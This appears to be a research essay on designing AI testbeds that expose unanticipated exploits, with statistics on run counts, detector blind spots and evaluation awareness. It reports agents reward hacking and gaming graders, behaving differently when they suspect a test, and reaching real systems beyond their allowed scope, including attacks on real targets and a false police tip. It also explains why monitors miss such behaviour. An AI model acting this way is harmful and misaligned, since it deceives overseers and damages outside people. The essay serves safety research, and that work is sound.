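When the original POET algorithm looked for new obstacle courses, Wang and colleagues had it compare their settings, such as the width of the gaps. *Enhanced POET* compares how agents perform on them instead. It runs all current and archived agents on a course and clips scores that are too low or too high to be informative. It then replaces the scores with ranks spread between −0.5 and 0.5. If *rᵢ*(*E*) is the rank of agent *i* on course *E*, the distance between two courses is

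*d*(*E*, *F*) = √( Σ (*rᵢ*(*E*) − *rᵢ*(*F*))² ).

A course's novelty is its average distance from the five courses nearest to it. Suppose three agents have ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. If a course with stumps reverses their order, its distance from the flat course is √(1 + 0 + 1), or about 1.4. The order could reverse with a walker that keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over high stumps. If a course looks different but leaves the order unchanged, its distance from the flat course is zero.

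An exploit could show up in this measure if only some agents used it, since a mediocre agent might then rank first. It could stay hidden if every agent used it, or if clipping reduced its score to that of an ordinary good run. The measure also can't detect a strategy until some agent has learned it.

### The cost of cheating and the cost of honest work

Tests of language-model agents suggest a more direct measure, which is the effort needed for the easiest exploit divided by the effort needed for the honest solution. In Thaman's log-searching task, the exploit took two tool calls and the honest solution took about eight, so the ratio was about 0.25. A lower ratio means that an agent saves a larger share of the effort by cheating.

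In that benchmark, successful honest runs took a median of 12 calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, where exploits were more common. If a typical exploit took two calls throughout, the ratios of exploit calls to honest calls are 0.17 and 0.09. Two levels of difficulty are too few to tell whether this ratio matters more than the number of calls saved. The medians also exclude failed honest runs, so they probably understate how many calls honest work takes when it often fails.

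The ratio would be better if it included the chance of success. If an honest attempt takes 12 calls and works half the time, an agent that can keep trying needs 24 calls on average. This adjustment covers puzzles such as versions of Wordle that allow fewer guesses. The count for the exploit should likewise include the calls an agent makes while looking for it. Even with these changes, the ratio wouldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had such different exploit rates on the same tasks.

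Nobody can calculate the ratio for an undiscovered exploit. The shortest exploit is the policy that takes the fewest calls to pass the grader while defeating the designer's intention, and a known exploit gives only an upper limit on that number. If the shortest known exploit takes 16 calls and the honest solution takes eight, cheating appears to take twice as many calls as honesty, but someone may later find an exploit that takes two. If the designer knows of no exploit, there isn't even an upper limit. Kolmogorov complexity has the same asymmetry, since finding a short program proves that *K* is no larger than its length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

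Exhaustive search avoids this problem only in very small environments. The grid with the box has only 25 two-step sequences, so a computer can try them all. An agent with a command line can type so many commands that nobody could try them all, even to find just the exploits that take a single call.

### Would the measures have warned the designers?

The two-agent maze, the CoastRunners lagoon and the large ecology each produced a strategy that a useful measure of complexity might have helped predict. Mining was new and unplanned, though not misaligned. The answers below are judgements based on how each environment works, not calculations.

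| Measure | Maze: one agent traps the other | CoastRunners: circling for points | Large grid world: mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | No, it fell when trapping became possible | No, it ignores points | Partly, since larger maps had more mining |
| Kolmogorov complexity | No, one more rule adds only a few bits | No, it doesn't show which policies score well | No, it hardly changes with map size |
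| Empowerment | Yes, if calculated for both agents | No, it ignores points | Partly, since a compass raises it |
| Shortest acceptable policy | No, it treats each random goal separately | Only if someone watched the policy | Undefined without a reward |
| PIC and POIC | No, for the same reason | No, they show only how easily points vary | Undefined without a reward |
| Effective horizon | No, for the same reason | Only if someone watched the policy | Undefined without a reward |
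| Agent rankings | Perhaps, if the new rule reordered the agents | Perhaps, if only some agents circled | Perhaps, with survival as the score |
| Exploit cost ÷ honest cost | Undefined without an honest task | Only once someone knew about the circling | Undefined without an honest task |

Empowerment does best in the maze. A human agent that moves freely can eventually reach up to 30 cells, which gives 4.9 bits. If the AI agent shuts it into two cells, its empowerment is 1 bit, however many steps the calculation covers. A map of the human agent's empowerment for each position of the AI agent would have shown this drop before any training. But the designers would have had to think of calculating empowerment for the agent that might lose control, not just for the one they were training.

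Empowerment would have been only a rough guide in the ecology. A compass raises an agent's empowerment on every terrain because it lets the agent observe the result of turning, but it helped populations to mine on an island and made no clear difference around a lake. Kolmogorov complexity would have been even less useful. If the same program generates the terrain at every size, increasing the width from 64 cells to 1,024 adds only about four bits, although the area grows 256-fold.

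A computer searching for the shortest policy that matches human scores in CoastRunners might soon have tried one that simply turns in a circle in the lagoon. A designer would have discovered the exploit by watching that policy, but would have concluded from its length alone that the game was easy. OpenAI discovered the same exploit through ordinary training.

### An experiment to test the measures

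Laidlaw and colleagues checked the effective horizon against training time, and Furuta and colleagues checked POIC against scores. Neither comparison separates rewards earned legitimately from those earned through exploits. Thaman's comparison of standard and hard tasks comes closer, but the tasks differed in more than how long they took to complete without exploits.

A better test could start with several hundred small grid worlds, each with a proxy reward for training and a true reward that the agents never receive. The worlds would vary independently in size, the number of movable objects, what the agent can observe, whether rewards renew, and the distance to the intended goal. In worlds this small, a computer could find the easiest policy that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, so the researchers would know exactly how much effort the easiest exploit takes.

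Researchers should choose the worlds before calculating any of the measures, because selecting worlds for a high value can favour those that score high without being complex, as with the chaotic games of Earle and Togelius. They would then write down what each measure predicts, train agents many times in each world, and record how often and how soon an exploit appeared. A measure would be worth using if it predicted these results in new worlds better than map size and the difficulty of the honest task did.

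Language-model agents need a separate test because they have prior knowledge that no measure of a grid world captures. The test could use tasks whose honest solutions take 8, 16 or 32 tool calls and whose planted exploits take 2, 4, 8 or 16, with the same grader, time limit and decoy files. A 2-call exploit in a task with an 8-call honest solution has the same ratio as a 4-call exploit in a task with a 16-call solution, but it saves 6 calls instead of 12. Comparing exploit rates between such pairs would show whether agents respond to the ratio or to the number of calls saved.

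Distinguishing an exploit rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent takes about 430 runs per combination by the usual statistical standards, so the 12 combinations would need about 5,200 runs per model. Thaman reports costs of $5 to $50 per run for leading models, which would bring the total to about $26,000 to $260,000 per model.

A measure that ranks the tasks correctly for planted exploits might not do so for unplanned ones. It could then help a designer adjust how tempting a known exploit is, but not find an unknown one. To test for this, the researchers should also give the tasks to people and agents who don't know the measures' values, let them look for flaws for a fixed time, and count the exploits that nobody planted.

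## Building safety testbeds that can surprise their designers

A planted exploit is easy to count because the designer knows where it is. Researchers can also build a testbed around failures that others have already described. The best-known example is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, which uses small grid worlds to provoke eight known problems, such as needless damage or interference with an off switch. A hidden performance function, separate from the agent's reward, measures how well the agent did what the designer wanted. In one world, an agent earns a reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. Standing on a certain square changes its view so that all the plants look watered, and an agent that stays there collects a high reward while its hidden score stays low.

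A hidden score allows software to compare agents without anyone watching a run. But someone has to know about a failure before writing the function that measures it, so an agent could do well on all eight problems and still fail in a way that none of them measures.

In 2026, some cybersecurity tests accidentally became testbeds for unplanned failures. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag. Anthropic runs such exercises before releasing its Claude models. In some exercises built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic conceded in September that its pre-release testing had not anticipated these incidents. It had never tried an exercise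 that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its scope.

One of the fictional targets also shared its name with a real company. These conditions are all ordinary, but nobody had combined them on purpose. Now that Anthropic knows about the combination, its pre-release tests include a deliberately misconfigured exercise. An open testbed can reveal new failures in this way, and tests that need fewer resources can then check every later model for them.

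### Noticing what no detector looks for

After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported. That search relied on AI agents and missed a set of relevant records, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2 per cent) for Claude to read more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

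That is good evidence about only one kind of failure. The quick scan selected records by signs of internet access, so Claude would never have read a run in which an agent deceived its grader without leaving such a sign. A detector for a known category of failure can miss a new exploit however many runs it searches.

Anthropic could search a second time only because it had kept the records. In *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat investigating incidents as a separate task from auditing a model before release and monitoring it in use. Logs kept for investigators should include the state of the environment as well as the agent's words and score, because the StarCraft exploit was not visible from the scores alone.

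An agent's explanation of its actions can mislead investigators. In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as the models had repeatedly written. In September, it said this claim was too strong and that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the incident that most worries the company, because they accepted the model's account of its surroundings. Investigators can check such an account against logs of what the agent did and what happened as a result.

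Finding out what a detector misses requires reading runs it did not flag. Thaman checked 50 such runs and found no exploits, but the true rate among unflagged runs could be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is higher than the exploit rate Thaman measured for eight of the 13 models on the standard tasks. The auditor should choose these runs at random, because reading only the highest-scoring runs may uncover more exploits but doesn't show how common they are among all unflagged runs.

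People can also dismiss a correct warning. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers had sometimes rejected flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. A second person should therefore also read a sample of rejected flags.

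Two separate audits can give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If one audit finds *a* distinct exploits, another finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

Suppose the audits find 12 and 10 exploits, with 6 in common. Between them they have found 16, and the estimated total is 20, so about four remain. The method assumes that finding an exploit in one audit makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two auditors with the same blind spots will find too many of the same exploits and conclude that they have found nearly everything, so it helps if one is a person reading logs and the other is software.

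An audit also can't establish whether an exploit was unanticipated, because many exploits look obvious afterwards and designers may come to believe that they half expected them. To avoid this, before the first run each designer can list the strategies they expect, give each a probability, and reserve some probability for anything not on the list. If a team reserves 5 per cent in each of 20 environments, it should meet an unlisted strategy in about one of them. If unlisted strategies appear in six, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000, the team has greatly overestimated its foresight. Someone other than the designers should judge whether a strategy matches the list, because an entry such as "the agent cheats somehow" would match almost anything.

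### How many runs are enough

If a strategy arises in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

A researcher who stops after 40 runs has about a 67 per cent chance (0.99⁴⁰) of missing a strategy that arises in 1 per cent of runs.

| How often the strategy arises | Seen at least once in 40 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
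| 10% of runs | 98.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 33% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 3% | 26% |

If a strategy never appears in *n* runs, the same formula gives an upper limit on its rate. At 95 per cent confidence, that limit is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. So 300 runs without the strategy limit its rate to about 1 per cent. If the true rate were just below that, a model that performs the task a million times a year would still use the strategy almost 10,000 times.

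Known incidents lie at both ends of this range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 35). At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem. By contrast, the three incidents in Anthropic's July search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such run.

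The second figure is an average over very different environments. All of Anthropic's incidents came from exercises by the same partner, and four of the six runs attacked the same target. Repeating a properly sealed exercise 70,000 times would not have produced any of them. The number of different environments can therefore matter more than the number of runs in each. Suppose one environment in 50 contains a certain flaw, and an agent that meets the flaw uses it 20 per cent of the time. With 300 runs to spend, the chance of seeing the exploit depends on how the researcher divides them:

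| Environments | Runs in each | Chance of seeing the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2% |
| 60 | 5 | 56% |
| 300 | 1 | 70% |

Many runs in one environment are still the better choice for measuring how often an agent uses a flaw that somebody has already found.

Runs that share a history aren't independent either. If a strategy arises during training, as box surfing did, each independent run requires training a new agent from the start, because ten trials of one trained agent mostly repeat the same result. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per agent and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same agent. With 30 agents, 10 trials each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If the strategy appears in none of them, the upper limit on its rate is about 5.5 per cent instead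 of 1.

A weak detector has a similar effect. If a strategy occurs in a fraction *p* of runs and the detector notices a fraction *s* of those cases, then 300 runs without a detection put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on *p* × *s*. If *s* is 60 per cent, the strategy could still occur in up to about 1.7 per cent of runs. For a kind of exploit that nobody has imagined, *s* could be zero, in which case no number of runs would help.

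A run must also last long enough for unanticipated strategies to emerge. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between a few runs of that length and many short ones, and the short ones may end before an agent has exhausted the honest approaches.

### When agents recognise the test

Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to study how its digital organisms cope with mutation, without letting them evolve to reproduce faster. Lehman and colleagues recount how he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved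 to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they seemed dead during the test and reproduced quickly once back in the population.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so a single test could miss them. He solved this by tracking reproduction in the population itself and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested, because the test differed from their usual environment and selection favoured any organism that happened to behave differently in the test.

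Language-model agents can reason explicitly about being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes these as runs in which the model raised the question of whether it was being evaluated. A model can raise that question without being convinced that it is being tested, and neither shows that it behaved differently as a result.

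Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached this score, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The important question for safety is whether a model behaves consistently, which it could do even if it noticed every test.

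The possible size of the problem is easy to calculate. If an agent recognises a fraction *q* of tests, and misbehaves at rate *r* when it doesn't recognise them and *r*′ when it does, then the test will measure

*qr*′ + (1 − *q*)*r*.

Suppose *q* is 0.96, and the agent never misbehaves in a test it recognises but does so 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then 0.4 per cent, and there is about a 30 per cent chance that 300 runs would contain none. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every suspicion is a certainty and always produces good behaviour.

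In the cybersecurity incidents, the models behaved badly despite the suspicion. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This could mean that they are harmless in the real world, or that they readily persuade themselves that a real system is fake.

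Experiments that varied the evidence given to the model favour the second reading for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted it from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI ran its own replications, and in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

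That recommendation is sound, but it doesn't extend to good behaviour, because an agent that suspects a test may behave well for that reason. A designer can measure this effect by running each task in two versions that differ only in how much they resemble a test, as Masumori and Ikegami did when they added a sentence describing the world as a game. If the results barely differ, the test is more trustworthy, at least for the signs of a test that the designer thought to vary.

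### Keeping surprises inside the testbed

The most convincing way to make a test look real is to use the real world, but Anthropic's experience shows the risk. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude running commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data and bypassing limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

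Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model made up a sighting and submitted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic reportedly discovered it on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

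The list of forbidden actions had the same weakness as a detector for known categories, because its writers had to think of each action in advance. "Random web pages" are about as varied as an environment can be, so they produced a surprise, and no list could have covered them. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

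AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into other people's software, although no real harm followed. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has tightened internet controls, added monitoring during runs and reconsidered how it designs tests, and that it could resume most evaluations by October. A later AISI post (2026) bases these changes on the principle that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

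Anthropic now asks outside partners who run cyber tests on its unreleased models to meet similar conditions. By default, the test has no internet connection, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation. Partners also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it. They write prompts that specify what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, as it did in the four incidents, the agent has a reason to doubt everything else it has been told. A monitor given the scope watches each run, and if the agent goes outside that scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

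These precautions also limit what researchers can discover with a testbed. A sealed environment can't contain a real police form, and a designer who adds an imitation has already thought of the problem. Monitors that stop a run at the first violation prevent researchers from seeing what the agent would have done next. If the simulation contains nothing real to damage, it may be better to let the run continue and study it afterwards. Monitoring may also become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

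An agent can carry what it learned in a flawed environment into others. Anthropic took 80 real training environments it knew were open to reward hacking and trained a model on them. In later tests, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems to a greater degree than it had before this training. Researchers should therefore keep agents trained in a testbed full of exploits out of ordinary use.

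### Proposals for safer open-ended search

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying the control of open-ended search in harmless systems before it matters in powerful ones. One of their experiments runs a search for a fixed time, then forks it into several copies that continue with different random numbers. The more the copies diverge, the more the outcome depended on chance events after the fork rather than on what came before it.

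Forking a run can help locate the origin of an exploit. Suppose an exploit appears in 2 of 100 runs started from scratch, in 5 of 100 copies forked from one of those 2 runs at generation 400, and in 60 of 100 copies forked from the same run at generation 500. Something between generations 400 and 500 made the exploit much more likely, so the researchers know which part of the log to read. They can't use the copies to estimate how common the exploit is, though, because the copies all inherit one unusual history.

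Anthropic applied the same technique to a language model by restarting runs from recorded points. In one case, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. It continued the attack in most of the restarted runs, so its original restraint may have been luck.

Ecoffet and colleagues also ask whether a search can discover useful things without ever trying dangerous ones. In a simple benchmark they propose, novelty search has to find as many new robot policies as possible without once evaluating a policy that crashes into a wall. A harder one gives the search a list of kinds of solution to find and a list of kinds to avoid. Searching this way would be valuable for real equipment, such as the fusion reactor whose coils came under strain. But the designer has to specify the forbidden region, and nobody can list failures they haven't imagined.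 A search that keeps well away from that region may also miss stepping stones to something useful. A sealed testbed has the opposite aim, since researchers want the crash to happen there, where it can do no damage.

Another proposal addresses the gap between simulation and reality by training agents in a simple simulator, then testing them in a more detailed one that stands in for the real world. For POET's walkers, this could mean changing some physical constants or rebuilding the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully represent transfer to the real world, but it is much quicker than building robots.

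The comparison would also help separate exploits caused by simulator errors from those caused by the reward. Sims's twitching swimmers should slow down in a more accurate simulator, but the boat in CoastRunners would score just as well by circling, because the scoring causes that exploit. An exploit that survives the change therefore probably comes from the reward or from an error that both simulators share. The comparison can't reveal strategies that depend on something both simulators leave out, as the evolved radio depended on radio waves.

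Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can certify an open-ended system as safe once and for all. Let *Rₜ*(*A*) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from an output *A*. They count an output as acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some times *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*,

*Rₜ*(*Aₜ*′) ≤ ε and *Rₜ*(*Aₜ*\*) > ε.

A system's early outputs can look safe when later ones do not. Safety then depends on time, so overseers have to keep evaluating the system as it changes. In one cited case, an agent built with the software OpenClaw reportedly set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. It took two weeks for anyone to notice that its behaviour had drifted.

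The practical advice is good, but the formula misses dangers that the observer has completely overlooked, which is the case that matters most here. Both halves use what the observer knows at time *t*, so the later output also looks safe. A better condition would compare the risk expected at time *t* with the harm that later occurs. Continuous evaluation also has the same limits as each test it repeats. Checking daily instead of monthly catches a known kind of drift sooner, but it doesn't help with an exploit that none of the checks can detect.

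Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) goes furthest towards solving recognition and containment together. It proposes raising agents inside sealed simulated worlds, with no information about the world outside. The simulated worlds would lack computers and any idea of a simulation, so the agents would have no reason to suspect a test. Researchers could watch how the agents treat one another, change the design and try again before letting any agent out.

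Current language models are poorly suited to this proposal because they learn from human writing, which is full of computers, simulations and AI safety tests. An agent that has read none of it would need a new and very expensive kind of training, and its behaviour might be weak evidence about the models that companies release. Errors in the simulation could also reveal that the world is artificial. Agents in much simpler worlds have found ways through walls and sources of free energy, and an agent able to reason about such a discovery might conclude that somebody had programmed its world. A world without computers also can't contain a flawed grading script or an exposed answer file, so the proposal is more promising for studying how agents treat each other than for finding exploits in software.

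### A design that changes one property at a time

Ecoffet and colleagues recommend varying the conditions of a search widely to see which ones steer its results. A testbed for language-model agents could do this with an ordinary office task. Suppose an agent has to match 40 invoices from a fictional company with the payments in its bank records. The designer wants it to check every invoice. Software generates 300 such companies, each with different names, amounts and errors, and produces six versions of each:

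| Version | What differs from the basic version |
|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing. One agent works alone, and the grader checks every match at the end |
| Gap in the rules | The grader checks only the totals |
| Intermediate steps | The agent also earns credit each time it closes a folder of invoices |
| Another agent | A second agent earns credit for finding the first one's mistakes |
| Size | The computer also holds hundreds of unrelated folders and several working programs |
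| Difficulty | A third of the payments lack a reference number, so the agent has to trace them through old messages |

The researchers seal the computer and check the seal before each batch of runs. They write the limits of the task as instructions. People complete a sample of every version honestly to make sure this is possible. The designers record which strategies they expect in each version and reserve some probability for unexpected ones. For the same half of the companies in every version, the instructions include a sentence stating that the work is an exercise.

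Each model then attempts every company once per version. With 300 companies, a strategy that arises in 1 per cent of runs has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but somebody still has to notice it. Software flags suspicious runs, and people read 300 randomly chosen runs from those it didn't flag. If those contain no exploits, probably at most about 1 per cent of the unflagged runs do. A few separate runs contain planted exploits, to measure how many the software and the readers catch. These are kept out of the other runs because an agent that finds a planted exploit may stop looking for others.

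Seeing an exploit takes fewer runs than showing which property caused it. Suppose a version with one property changed produces an exploit in some companies, and the basic version never does. If the change made no difference, each exploit would be equally likely to occur in either version, so the probability of eight in one and none in the other would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8 per cent. Eight exploits are therefore just enough to meet the usual 5 per cent standard after correcting for six comparisons. To get eight in 300 runs, the property must raise the exploit rate to nearly 3 per cent, and reliably linking it to rarer exploits requires more runs of that version.

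When the readers find something new, they can restart the run from several earlier points to see when the exploit became likely. They can also rebuild the task with different accounting software to check whether the exploit depends on a bug in one program. Someone who did not design the task then decides whether the strategy defeats the task's purpose. An agent that writes a script to match all the invoices at once might surprise the designers and still do what they wanted.

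Changing one property at a time will miss exploits that require more than one change. Dharna and colleagues believe that the flower-watching in Pokemon Red required three ingredients, in which case a test that added them separately would have found nothing. The testbed therefore needs a seventh version with all five changes at once, which brings the total to 2,100 runs per model. At the per-run costs Thaman reports, the runs would total between $10,500 and $105,000.

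If an exploit appears only in the seventh version, the researchers can remove one change at a time and do another 300 runs for each removal. If the exploit disappears when they remove the second agent, for example, it needed that agent, at least in this model and task. But the exploit might survive each individual removal, as EQU often did in Avida. The researchers would then have to remove the changes in pairs, and testing all ten pairs would take another 3,000 runs.
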